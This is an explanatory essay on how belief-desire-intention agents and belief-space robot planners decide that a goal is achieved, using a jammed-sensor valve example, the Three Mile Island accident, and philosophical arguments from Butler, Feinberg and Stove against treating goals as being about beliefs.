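# Whether any agent can evaluate goals except through its own beliefs

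## What it means to judge a goal by beliefs

In artificial intelligence and the philosophy of action, an agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Agents learn about the world through senses or sensors, and what they learn can be wrong. An agent may therefore stop working on a goal because it wrongly believes the goal has been achieved. This can happen in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a well-known family of programs, because they have an explicit rule that a goal counts as achieved when the agent believes it is. One defence of the rule is that every agent has to judge success by some internal representation of the world, so no agent could do otherwise.

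Suppose an operator tells a robot to close a valve on a water pipe. The robot turns the wheel until its sensor reads "closed". It stores the sentence "the valve is closed", records the goal as achieved and stops. But the sensor has jammed, and water is still running through the open valve.

The *world state* is how things are outside the agent, whether or not the agent can detect it. Here the valve is open. An *observation* is what the sensors or other inputs deliver at a given moment, here the reading "closed". A *belief* is what the agent's internal store or model holds about the world. BDI programs keep their beliefs as a set of sentences, like the one the robot stored, while many planning programs keep a probability distribution over possible world states. The robot's *goal* is that the valve be closed, and its *achievement test* is the step where it decides it has reached the goal and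 stops pursuing it. The robot never observes the valve's position directly and must infer it from a reading that normally matches it, so the position is a *latent variable* in the robot's model.

People have made the same mistake with a real valve. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that control room instruments indicated the valve was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out of it as steam. Among other things, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the reactor core overheated and partly melted. The light on the control panel showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators inferred from this that the valve had closed.

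### Where the design came from

A BDI agent is a program with explicit beliefs, desires (or goals), and intentions, which are the plans it is committed to. The idea comes from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats human intentions as elements of partial plans of action. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches a machine based on this idea, and *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) formalizes it in logic.

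Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why such a program needs beliefs, using the example of a system that schedules aircraft landings. The right schedule depends on the wind, but the system receives wind data only from some aircraft, at some times and in some places, so it can't sense the whole wind field at once. It therefore needs a component that stores the information and changes after each new observation. They call that component the system's beliefs, whether it is a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. In a panel discussion, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), Georgeff adds that the world changes and the system sees only a small part of it, so it must remember past events and events that are now out of view.

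The beliefs don't have to be true. Rao and Georgeff distinguish belief from knowledge on this ground in a footnote to the 1995 paper. A program may rely on assumptions, such as how accurate its sensors are, that sometimes fail. The designers of BDI systems had therefore allowed for cases like the robot with the jammed sensor.

### The argument that the test is unavoidable

The claim that a program needs beliefs is fairly modest. The defence of the BDI achievement test is the stronger claim that an agent has only its beliefs to judge by.

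1. An agent acts only on its internal states. If a difference in the world makes no difference inside the agent, it makes no difference to what the agent does.
2. The world reaches those internal states only through sensors and inference.
3. Deciding that a goal has succeeded is one of the things an agent does. Every verdict on success is therefore a verdict of the agent's own representation.
4. The BDI test is therefore unavoidable, and a design is not flawed for doing what every design must do.

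Two robots illustrate the argument. They have the same program and the same history, and each has a sensor jammed at "closed". One robot stands at an open valve and the other at a closed one. Because they receive the same observation, they form the same belief and reach the same verdict, which is wrong for the robot at the open valve.

Let *w* be the world state and *o* = *h*(*w*) the observation it produces. The agent combines *o* with its earlier belief *b*₀ to form a new belief *b* = *f*(*b*₀, *o*), and its achievement test gives the verdict *v* = *g*(*b*). If two world states produce the same observation, so that *h*(*w*₁) = *h*(*w*₂), an agent that starts from the same *b*₀ in both will form the same *b* and reach the same *v*, whatever *f* and *g* are. A programmer therefore cannot make the two robots reach different verdicts by rewriting the achievement test, because that changes only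 *g*.

An engineer would probably respond by fitting a flow meter to the pipe. This changes *h* so that an open valve and a closed one normally produce different observations, which gives the robot at the open valve a way to find out that it is open. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that the verdict is still *g*(*b*), since the flow meter only adds another observation, and flow meters can jam too. The defender can say much the same about an *outside check*, a verdict on success from something other than the agent, such as a person, a monitor or a test program. An inspector who walks over to the valve and looks at it is also an agent forming a belief, and the argument is supposed to cover every agent.

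### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that an agent can only evaluate its goals through its beliefs. Whenever it judges its own success, it relies on some internal representation of the world.

The strong conclusion has two versions. The first is that goals are about beliefs, so the robot was pursuing the stored sentence "the valve is closed" all along. The second, which leaves open what goals are about, is that no design ties an agent's goals to the world better than any other, because in every design the agent ends up judging a representation.

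These are easy to confuse, since anyone who defends the BDI test by saying "every agent judges by its beliefs" might mean any of them. But they have different consequences for the robot at the open valve. If only the weak conclusion holds, the robot has made a mistake, and we can ask how to make such mistakes rarer. If goals are about beliefs, the robot has met its own goal because it has the stored sentence, and the operator was wrong to think that the goal concerned a pipe. If no design does better than another, buying a flow meter was a waste of money, because the robot's judgment depends no more closely on the state of the valve with the meter than without it.

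Nate Soares's *The Stamp Collector* (2015) gives a fictional example of the first version. A robot collects stamps, and some onlookers argue that it is really maximising a stamp counter inside its own head. Soares tells the story to reject that inference.

The four steps are about verdicts and include no premise about the content of a goal. The version about content needs such a premise, for example that an agent can pursue only what it can directly access. To reach the version about designs, one must instead add that all routes from the world to a belief are equally good, or that their quality doesn't matter.

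### Three moments at which beliefs enter

"Evaluating a goal" can mean things that happen at different times, and beliefs have a different job at each of them.

An agent first needs beliefs when it chooses a plan. Before the robot touches the wheel, it has to predict what turning the wheel will do, and it picks an action that it predicts will close the valve. Bratman and colleagues describe rational behaviour in general as producing actions that further an agent's goals, based on her conception of the world. In their architecture, the library of known plans can count as part of the agent's beliefs, since it consists of beliefs about what effects actions have under different conditions. Philosophers often define desire in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories tie desire to action, and a common version holds that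 to desire *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring *p* about. False beliefs at this stage make the attempt itself go wrong. A robot that is wrong about which way the thread runs will open the valve further while trying to shut it.

The test for whether a goal has been achieved comes later and depends on a belief about the present. Rao and Georgeff define a "blindly committed" agent as one that maintains an intention until it believes it has achieved it. Their "single-minded" agent also gives up once it no longer believes success is possible. Other BDI work follows the same pattern. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, for example, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues write a goal's success condition as a formula over the agent's beliefs. The test can fail in either direction. If the sensor is jammed at "closed", the robot stops too early,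 and if it is jammed at "open", the robot keeps trying to close a valve it has already shut.

An agent can also revise an earlier judgment. Suppose the robot passes the same pipe an hour later, detects water on the floor and corrects its record to show that the valve was open all along. The correction doesn't alter the valve's position at the earlier moment, only the robot's judgment about it. The new judgment still depends on a belief, but that belief rests on more evidence because the robot has now observed the water.

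Winikoff and colleagues give an example of why an agent might need to check its goal again after finishing a plan. A hungry cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there onto a table where there is food. Suppose a person takes the food away in the meantime. The cat carries out its plan perfectly but finds nothing to eat, so the plan has succeeded without achieving the goal. A program that recorded success as soon as it finished the last step of a plan would miss this failure.

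### What a goal is about

All three moments concern how an agent deals with a goal. They are separate from the goal's *satisfaction condition*, which is what must be true for the agent to have met the goal, not how anyone finds out whether it has.

The usual view in philosophy is that if an agent wants *p*, she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where *p* is true. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting What You Want*, call this the Satisfaction-is-Truth Principle, and they think it is false. Their character Millie wants to drink milk, but drinking spoiled milk would not give her what she wants, so her desire is satisfied only if *p* comes true in a particular way. An operator who wants a valve closed might likewise be unhappy with a robot that closed it by crushing the pipe. The two sides disagree about which worlds satisfy a desire, but both hold that whether a world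 satisfies it depends on how things are in that world.

Philosophers also separate beliefs from desires by direction of fit. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* summarises the distinction: beliefs have the function of fitting the world, and desires have the function of getting the world to fit them. Correcting the stored sentence fixes a mismatch between it and the valve, while turning the wheel fixes a mismatch between the valve and the goal.

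The valve allows for three kinds of goal, which differ only in their satisfaction conditions:

- A *world-directed goal* has a world state as its satisfaction condition: the valve is closed.
- A *belief-directed goal* has the agent's own belief as its satisfaction condition: the robot is sure that the valve is closed.
- An *observation-directed goal* has an input as its satisfaction condition: the sensor reads "closed".

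When everything works, the three goals are either all met or all unmet, so nobody watching the robot could tell which one it had. When something breaks, one goal can be met while another is not. The first case in the table is the original story. In the second, a technician has told the robot about the jammed sensor, and the robot has dropped its belief that the valve is closed. In the third, the sensor has jammed at "open", but the robot finds the pipe dry and correctly infers that the valve is closed.

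| Goal | Valve open, sensor reads "closed", robot trusts it | Valve open, sensor reads "closed", robot knows of the fault | Valve closed, sensor reads "open", robot infers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-directed | not met | not met | met |
| Belief-directed | met | not met | met |
| Observation-directed | met | met | not met |

Belief-directed and observation-directed goals are not odd in themselves. A safety inspector may need to make sure that a valve is closed, and she still has to check it if it was closed before she arrived. A technician testing the display may care only that it can show "closed", and not about the pipe.

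Rao and Georgeff's logic can express the distinction. GOAL(*φ*) means the agent has *φ* as a goal, and BEL(*φ*) means it believes *φ*. GOAL can apply to BEL(*φ*), so a programmer can write GOAL(*closed*) for the world-directed goal and GOAL(BEL(*closed*)) for the belief-directed one. The two formulas have different truth conditions, and Rao and Georgeff explicitly allow intentions about beliefs as well as intentions about actions. An observation-directed goal requires only a predicate for what the sensor reads, not a special operator.

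Some theories of desire give appearances a larger role than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one on which to desire *p* is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that *p*. Even on this theory, the agent still desires *p*, and the seeming explains when she feels pleasure. A person who desires that her friend be safe would feel pleasure on hearing a false report of his safety. To conclude from this theory that goals are about beliefs, one would have to say that the false report gave her what she desired. For the robot, the corresponding claim is that an operator who tries to give it a goal about the world can only succeed in giving it a goal about its beliefs.

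## How BDI programs and belief-space planners decide that a goal is achieved

A BDI program represents its goals and beliefs in the same formal language, so it can check whether a goal is achieved by testing whether its stored beliefs imply the goal. The interpreter, the loop that runs the program, repeats this test as the beliefs change. Planners that work with probabilities use a similar test, but they also need a threshold for how sure the agent must be that the goal is achieved.

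### One cycle of an interpreter

Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* describes the full execution cycle of a BDI language called CANPLAN2. A CANPLAN2 agent has a belief base, a library of plans and a set of intentions. In each cycle, the interpreter executes one step of an intention, takes in any external events, and then updates the agent's goals. The programmer writes a goal as Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), where the agent runs the program *P* to achieve the success condition *s* and gives up if the failure condition *f* becomes true.

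Suppose the valve robot has the goal Goal(*closed*, *turn wheel*, *stuck*). It makes its mistake in the following cycle:

1. The interpreter executes the next step of the plan, and the robot turns the wheel.
2. The jammed sensor delivers the event +*closed*, which is CANPLAN2's notation for sensor input that the valve is closed. The interpreter adds *closed* to the belief base *B*.
3. The interpreter tests the success condition. *B* now implies *closed*, written *B* ⊨ *closed*, so the test succeeds.
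4. The interpreter replaces the goal, along with whatever is left of its plan, with an empty program. The robot has nothing more to do about the valve.

The world affects this cycle only at step 2. Sardina and Padgham define the environment as a function that takes the actions performed so far and returns a set of events. They require that it never return +*b* together with −*b* (the input that *b* is false), but the definition does not represent whether *b* is true. If a jammed sensor at an open valve and a working sensor at a closed one deliver the same events, the two situations count as the same environment in the language.

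Some code also has to turn raw readings into sentences such as *closed*. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, show this step for a cleaning robot written in AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language. The robot has the goal of keeping its battery charged. One rule deletes the belief *battery charged* when the level falls below 20%, and another adds it when the level reaches 100%. At 50% neither rule applies, so the robot believes its battery is charged if the level is falling from 100%, but not if it is still recharging from below 20%. The programmer decided what counts as charged by choosing these two thresholds. The interpreter tests the goal by checking only whether the belief is present.

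An interpreter can also add beliefs without any observation. In CANPLAN2 the programmer lists the facts that each action makes true or false, and the interpreter updates the belief base from that list as soon as the agent performs the action. If the list for turning the wheel includes *closed*, the robot believes the valve is closed once it has turned the wheel, even if it has no sensor. A plan can also contain a direct instruction to add a belief.

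Hübner and colleagues add a test for plans that can finish without achieving their goal. When a robot has to reach a certain location, the test comes after the travelling step, and the plan fails if the robot doesn't believe it has arrived. They describe such a plan as succeeding only if the goal is "actually (believed to be) achieved". The words in brackets are needed because the test checks the belief base. The plan fails if the robot stops halfway and correctly believes it is there, but it may still succeed if a faulty position sensor leads the robot to believe it has arrived.

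### World states in the definition, beliefs in the rules

CANPLAN2 grew out of an earlier language, CAN, which Winikoff and colleagues introduced in 2002. They describe the declarative aspect of a goal as the state of the world that the agent seeks, written Env ⊨ *s*, meaning that *s* is true in the environment. They also require an agent to drop the goal of achieving *s* when *s* is true. Neither statement mentions the agent's beliefs.

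They make the requirement precise with a sequence of world states *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂, …, including changes caused by other people or natural events. Pursuing Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) must produce a sequence that ends at the first state in which *s* or *f* is true, or continues forever if there is no such state. The goal succeeds if *s* is true in the final state and fails if *f* is. If the plan *P* runs out before either condition is true, the agent pursues the goal again from the current state. By this definition, the robot at the open valve hasn't succeeded, whatever its belief base contains.

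An interpreter can't look up the world state *S*, so the execution rules use the belief base *B*. While a plan runs, the interpreter watches a set of conditions that includes the success condition *s* and the failure condition *f*. A rule called *check*, which takes precedence over every other rule, interrupts the plan as soon as the beliefs imply one of these conditions. The interpreter then removes the goal and reports success if the condition is *s*, or failure if it is *f*. It therefore declares success when *B* ⊨ *s*, although the definition of success requires *S* ⊨ *s*.

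Winikoff and colleagues connect the two with a pair of propositions. One of them states that a goal succeeds from a given world state, in the sense of the definition, exactly when the rules carry the interpreter to success. Both propositions start from the assumption that the beliefs approximate the world state, which they spell out as *S* ⊨ *c* if and only if *B* ⊨ *c*. This assumption has two parts:

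- If *B* ⊨ *c*, then *S* ⊨ *c*. The agent has no false beliefs about the conditions it tests.
- If *S* ⊨ *c*, then *B* ⊨ *c*. The agent doesn't miss any of these conditions when they are true.

A jammed sensor can break either part, depending on where it is stuck. The propositions are correct, but they don't apply to a robot with a jammed sensor.

The hungry cat example shows how much depends on the assumption. In the full story, a person moves the chair while the cat is on it, so the cat can no longer jump to the table. It plans a new route via a shelf, finds food that someone has left there, and immediately drops its goal. In the sample program, a step called "human intervention" stands for the person moving the chair. This step deletes the cat's belief that it can jump from the chair to the table and adds the belief that it can jump from the chair to the ledge. The program thus represents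 an event in the room as an edit to the cat's beliefs, so the cat can't fail to notice it.

The goal condition *at food* is that the cat is in a place where there is food. Suppose instead that the person takes the food away while the cat is in the air and nobody edits the beliefs, so the belief base still contains "there is food on the table". The plan for jumping ends by recording the table as the cat's new location. The beliefs now imply *at food*, so the *check* rule applies and the goal of reaching food succeeds.

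The cat's next plan is to eat, which has the same two beliefs as its conditions: where the food is and where the cat is. The rules treat every action as successful, although Winikoff and colleagues note that a check isn't hard to add. So the cat performs the eating action, deletes the belief that there is food on the table, and then deletes the belief that it is hungry. The larger goal of not being hungry now succeeds too, even though the table the cat is standing on has no food and its stomach is empty.

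Winikoff and colleagues describe the cat as reaching the table and finding no food. This assumes that the cat looks at the table and corrects its belief, but their sample program has no step for this. Sardina and Padgham point out that sensors could not directly update an agent's beliefs in CAN, and only plans could change them. They added sensor events in CANPLAN2. With these events, a cat that sees the empty table can delete the old belief before it tests the goal, but it still depends on its eyes to deliver the right event.

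### No goal that the agent already believes achieved

de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, build the test into the definition of an agent's state. In their language, which is called GOAL, a mental state is a pair made up of a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ. No goal in Γ may be a contradiction, and none may follow from the beliefs in Σ. If B *φ* means that the agent believes *φ*, and G *φ* that it has *φ* as a goal, this gives the axiom

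B *φ* → ¬G *φ*.

A GOAL agent therefore can't be in a state where it believes that the valve is closed and also has the goal of closing it. To keep to this, the interpreter updates the goals in the same step as the beliefs. If an action changes the beliefs from Σ to Σ′, the new goal base is

Γ′ = Γ \ {*ψ* ∈ Γ : Σ′ ⊨ *ψ*},

which is the old goal base without the goals that the new beliefs imply. The axiom also restricts which goals an agent can take on. An operator who notices water running through the pipe and orders the robot to close the valve will get nowhere while the robot trusts its sensor, because the instruction for adopting a goal is undefined when the agent already believes that goal achieved. The operator has to correct the belief first.

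The semantics of GOAL has no component that represents the world. De Boer and colleagues treat a basic action as an update to the agent's beliefs, and they define a run of the program as an infinite sequence of mental states and actions. A formal proof that a GOAL agent achieves a goal therefore shows only that the agent comes to believe the goal is achieved.

The axiom governs when an agent may have a goal but doesn't change the goal's content. The sentence *closed* in the goal base is the same sentence that the belief base would contain. GOAL allows only sentences without a belief operator as goals, so a programmer can't use it to write the belief-directed goal of being sure that the valve is closed.

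### Commitment strategies

An agent's *commitment strategy* is its rule for how long to keep a goal or intention. GOAL agents follow blind commitment by default, although a programmer can override this with an explicit instruction to drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff compare their own strategies with two that Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque described in 1990. In each case, *φ* is what the agent is trying to bring about:

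- A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until BEL(*φ*).
- A single-minded agent keeps it until BEL(*φ*) or ¬BEL(optional ◊*φ*). The second formula means that the agent doesn't believe there is still a possible future in which *φ* comes true.
- An open-minded agent keeps it until BEL(*φ*) or ¬GOAL(optional ◊*φ*), so it can also stop because it no longer has the goal.
- Cohen and Levesque's "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal achieved or believes it unachievable.
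- Their agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds. Hübner and colleagues give the example of a robot on its way to fetch a beer, which should stop if it realises that its owner no longer wants one.

All of these conditions are about the agent's beliefs or goals, so the agent can stop even when *φ* is false and still possible.

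Rao and Georgeff also treat doubt differently from Sardina and Padgham. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes something only if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. A single-minded robot that thinks a valve *might* be rusted solid therefore doesn't believe it can close the valve, and may give up. Sardina and Padgham call an agent single-minded if its beliefs imply neither the success condition nor the failure condition of any goal it is pursuing. Their robot would keep trying until it actually believed the valve was stuck.

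Truth comes into Rao and Georgeff's theory through a separate axiom. They first prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe *φ*. The agent keeps its intention either until it believes *φ* or forever, and another of their axioms rules out keeping an intention forever, so the agent must at some point believe *φ*. To reach the conclusion that *φ* will actually be true, they add the Axiom of True Beliefs,

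BEL(*φ*) ⊃ *φ*,

where ⊃ means "implies". They call an agent that satisfies it "competent", and they concede that real agents often find it difficult to live up to, since it covers beliefs about the future as well. They suggest limiting it to beliefs about the present, or about simple actions. The robot with the jammed sensor fails even the limited version, because its belief about the present position of the valve is false.

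Rao and Georgeff point out a weakness in their theorem about belief. Its proof doesn't use the axiom that connects intentions to actions, so the agent comes to believe it has succeeded whether or not it acts on its goal. They then prove a further theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs while doing so. This agent also comes to believe *φ*, but Rao and Georgeff again need the Axiom of True Beliefs to show that it achieves *φ*.

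Sardina and Padgham prove that a CANPLAN2 agent that starts out single-minded stays that way, which they explain as meaning that the agent will never desire goals that are "currently true". Their definition of single-mindedness supports the narrower claim that the agent never pursues a goal it believes to be true. A robot that keeps trying to close an already closed valve still satisfies the theorem if its sensor is jammed at "open", because it believes the valve is open.

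### What goes wrong, and what later evidence can repair

An agent can be wrong about whether it has achieved its goal or whether it still can. In each case, it may hold a false belief or fail to notice a fact.

| Error | The world | The agent's beliefs | What the program does | When the belief is put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | Goal not achieved | Goal achieved | Records success and drops the goal | The goal stays dropped unless something adopts it again |
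| Continuing after unnoticed success | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved | Keeps working on it | The program drops the goal at its next test |
| Giving up wrongly | Goal achievable | Goal impossible | Records failure and drops the goal | The goal stays dropped unless something adopts it again |
| Persisting without hope | Goal impossible | Goal still possible | Keeps working on it | The program drops the goal at its next test |

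Errors in which the agent keeps going are easier to repair. The agent still has the goal, and the interpreter tests it again on every cycle, so one correct observation is enough to end the mistake. The wasted effort may still do harm, for instance if the robot damages the valve by forcing the wheel.

Correcting the belief doesn't restore the goal once the program has dropped it. When the robot finds the water on the floor an hour later, it deletes the sentence *closed* from its beliefs. GOAL's update rule removes goals that the agent believes achieved, but no corresponding rule restores a goal when the agent stops believing this, so the robot now correctly believes that the valve is open but has no goal of closing it.

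One way to deal with this is a pattern that Hübner and colleagues describe for maintenance goals, which are goals of keeping something true. Whenever the agent deletes the belief *g*, the pattern creates a new goal of achieving *g*. The robot that finds water on the floor would then go back to the valve. The pattern wouldn't help a robot that had wrongly decided the valve was stuck, because that robot never believed the valve was closed and so has no belief to delete.

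Sardina and Padgham's rules for generating goals would cover that case. In their example, a robot that believes the room is dirty and not busy can adopt the goal of cleaning it. With a similar rule, the valve robot could adopt the goal of closing the valve whenever it believes that the valve is open and not stuck. The rule would apply as soon as the robot learned that the wheel could turn after all.

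A larger goal can have the same effect. Under another axiom of GOAL, if an agent has a goal that implies *ψ*, then *ψ* is also a goal unless the agent believes *ψ*. A robot with the goal "the valve is closed and the pipe is drained" doesn't have the separate goal of closing the valve while it believes the valve is closed. If it stops believing this before the pipe is drained, closing the valve becomes a goal again. Larger goals also limit the harm of giving up wrongly. Sardina and Padgham describe an agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda because it is thirsty, concludes that the soda is sold out and buys a bottle of water. Even if there was more soda in the back room, the agent has still quenched its thirst.

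The failure condition needs care because many programs treat a missing fact as false. Winikoff and colleagues let the cat give up if there is no food anywhere, but the starting beliefs in their worked example list only where the cat is and which jumps it can make. If the program treated missing facts as false, as the language Prolog does, the cat would conclude that there was no food and give up before looking round the room. Its belief base would be the same whether it had no record of food or had checked and found none.

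### Goals written as probabilities

Robot planners can avoid this by storing how likely each possibility is. *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2013) describes a robot system whose belief is a probability distribution over world states. The system's *state estimator* revises the distribution after every action and observation. The planner chooses actions by their predicted effect on the distribution, which is why this is called planning in *belief space*.

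The goal is a condition on the distribution. "The cup is in the cupboard with probability greater than 0.95" becomes BIn(*cup*, *cupboard*, 0.05), where 0.05 is the permitted chance of error. For an object that might be in any of several locations, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez define the test as

BLoc(*l*, *ε*) is true when Pr(object is at *l*) ≥ 1 − *ε*.

The robot keeps planning and acting until its current belief passes the test. From the planner's point of view, the state estimator is part of the environment, and the planner's job is to drive the belief into the desired set. The condition it tests is therefore, in form, about belief, as it is in a BDI program. Another condition, BVLoc(*ε*), is true when the robot is sure where the object is, wherever that may be. The robot can satisfy this condition by looking, without moving anything.

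In a small example with three locations, numbered 0, 1 and 2, a robot has to believe with probability greater than 0.95 that an object is in location 0. It starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three locations. An attempt to move the object fails 20% of the time and leaves it where it was. The robot misses the object 20% of the time when it looks at the right location, and reports seeing it 10% of the time when it looks at a wrong one.

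The robot can't reach the goal just by moving the object, because moves are too unreliable to bring the chance of error below 5%. It also has to look afterwards, and a single sighting will raise the probability to 0.95 only if it was already about 0.7. The planner works backwards through requirements like these and adds up the cost of each step, with a higher cost for a look that is unlikely to find the object. Its first plan is to look at location 0 twice, on the optimistic assumption that the robot will see the object there both times. The first look finds nothing, so the robot makes a new plan, the first of three. The table shows its beliefs after each action, calculated from the error rates above using Bayes' rule.

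| Action | Result | Location 0 | Location 1 | Location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Look at 0 | Not seen | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Look at 2 | Not seen | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Look at 0 | Not seen | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Look at 1 | Seen | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Move from 1 to 0 | – | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Look at 0 | Seen | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At 0.96 the robot passes the test and stops. With a threshold of 0.7 it could have stopped straight after the move, without checking the result. With a threshold of 0.99 it would have needed to see the object in location 0 once more.

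Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez tested the full system in simulation and on a PR2, a wheeled robot with arms and cameras. In one example, the robot has to move a cup to a region on the left side of a table. At the start, it is very unsure where the objects on the table are. By the end, it has put the cup in the region and knows the cup's position precisely. It is still unsure about a second cup, which was irrelevant to the task, because it looked only as much as the goal required.

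### What the threshold makes explicit

A BDI belief base made up of plain sentences cannot record the probability of 0.96. After the last look, it would contain "the object is in location 0", just as it would if the sensor were never wrong. If the perception code adds that sentence after one sighting, the programmer has in effect chosen a threshold, but nobody can see it in the goal or change it for a more important task. A threshold goal specifies the permitted chance of error and gives the planner a reason to look again when the evidence is too weak. If the probabilities are accurate, at most one in twenty verdicts at the 0.95 threshold will be false.

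A distribution also distinguishes ignorance from disbelief. A robot that has never looked for the object might give each of the three locations a probability of one third, then give location 0 a much lower probability after looking there carefully and finding nothing. The program that made the cat give up before looking for food couldn't represent this difference.

Earlier work on robot planning distinguished reaching a goal from knowing that one has reached it. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez trace back to 1984 a line of research on strategies guaranteed to do both. Their own planner does not provide this guarantee and allows a stated level of risk.

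The stated risk is accurate only if the model used to calculate it is accurate. Suppose the valve robot uses the same error rates for its sensor, which reads "closed" 80% of the time at a closed valve and 10% of the time at an open one. If the robot starts with a 0.5 probability that the valve is closed, one "closed" reading raises it to 0.89, below the 0.95 threshold. A second "closed" reading raises it to 0.98, and the robot stops. But if the valve is open and the sensor is jammed on "closed", the second reading adds no information. The calculation still treats the two readings as independent, so the robot stops at an open valve after assigning a 0.98 probability to its being closed.

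Now suppose the model includes a 5% chance that the sensor has been jammed at "closed" from the start. Two "closed" readings then raise the robot's confidence to about 0.92, but further ones lower it, because a long unbroken run suggests a jam. Rereading the sensor will therefore never get the robot to 0.95. To reach it, a planner would need another action, such as looking at the pipe. A programmer could write a BDI rule that requires a second kind of evidence, but here that requirement follows from the threshold and the model.

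The PR2 system has gaps of this kind too. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez assume that the robot always identifies objects correctly, and that objects stay where they are unless the robot is holding them. If the system detects an object somewhere highly unlikely given its current beliefs, it rejects the detection as an outlier. This protects it from stray errors in the camera data. But if someone moved the cup across the table after the robot had become sure where it was, the robot might reject the observation that would have corrected its belief.

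They require more accuracy from the state estimator than from the planning model. The planning model can be rough, because the robot can tell from its updated belief when an action hasn't worked as predicted, and then plan again. The estimator has to be as accurate as possible, they write, because the belief is the robot's only summary of its past actions and observations. If the estimator is wrong, the robot checks its goal against a wrong belief and also replans from it.

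## Whether judging by beliefs makes the beliefs the goal

CANPLAN2, GOAL and the belief-space planner all stop working on a task when the agent's beliefs meet a condition. This does not necessarily mean that the agent's only goal was to have beliefs that meet the condition. Philosophers have argued for centuries about a very similar inference concerning people.

### All my desires are mine

Psychological egoism is the theory that people ultimately want only their own good. One popular argument for it is that, because every desire I act on is my own, I am trying to satisfy myself whenever I act, so everything I do is selfish.

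Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), accepts that love of one's neighbour is as much one's own affection as self-love is, and that the pleasure of gratifying it is one's own. But he distinguishes who has a desire from what the desire is for. Self-love has an internal object, one's own happiness, while hunger, ambition and revenge have objects outside the person. He points out that people couldn't enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone unless they already had an appetite for food, so the pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure.

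Butler objects that calling every desire self-love "is not the language of mankind", and that we would still need new words to distinguish a person who coolly calculates his own advantage from one who ruins himself to help a friend or destroy an enemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with two soldiers, one who sacrifices himself and one who pushes somebody else onto a grenade to avoid being blown up. If doing what one most desires is enough to make an act selfish, the two soldiers are equally selfish.

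Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, restates the reply as a point of logic. "Every voluntary action is prompted by a motive of the agent's own" is a tautology, so it cannot entail the factual claim about people that "every voluntary action is prompted by a selfish motive." A motive is selfish because of what it aims at, regardless of where it comes from.

The argument about goals and beliefs makes a similar move:

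- Every verdict on success is a verdict of the agent's own beliefs.
- Therefore, every goal has the agent's own beliefs as its satisfaction condition.

The first sentence is about who does the judging, and the second is about what the agent wants. A defender might object that the first is more than a tautology, because in a BDI program the belief makes the program stop. Feinberg answers a similar argument, that pleasure may be what people want because they usually feel it when they get what they want. He uses William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal on every crossing even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. The robot needs a belief to finish its task, as the liner needs coal to cross, but this doesn't show that the belief is the robot's goal.

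Feinberg also tries to use the argument against its own conclusion. In a possibly apocryphal story, Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to pull some piglets out of a swamp while their mother squeals. He then tells his companion that he acted selfishly, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg replies that rescuing the piglets could bring Lincoln peace of mind only because he already cared what happened to them.

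This reply doesn't carry over completely to the robot. The belief that the valve is closed ends the robot's task only because its goal mentions the valve, and a robot that had to shut a hatch would need a different belief. But the goal of *being sure that the valve is closed* also mentions the valve. So Butler and Feinberg remove a reason for thinking that all goals are about beliefs, but they don't prove that any particular goal isn't. Feinberg also allows that people might always be deceiving themselves about their motives. He calls the egoist's argument from self-deception inconclusive rather than fallacious, because nobody has supplied the evidence it depends on.

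### The worst argument in the world

In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. Half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* (Franklin 2002) reports that Stove awarded himself the prize for the argument that we cannot know things as they are in themselves, because we can know them only as they are related to us, or through our own forms of perception, or under our own concepts.

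Stove's parody is that we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. Franklin also quotes Alan Olding's shorter version, "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." Each argument starts from the means by which people do something and concludes that they cannot do it.

This reasoning can lead to both versions of the strong conclusion. The first is that, because an agent can pursue a closed valve only through its beliefs about the valve, it can pursue only beliefs, not a closed valve. The second is that, because every design judges success through a representation, no design ties its judgments to the world better than another.

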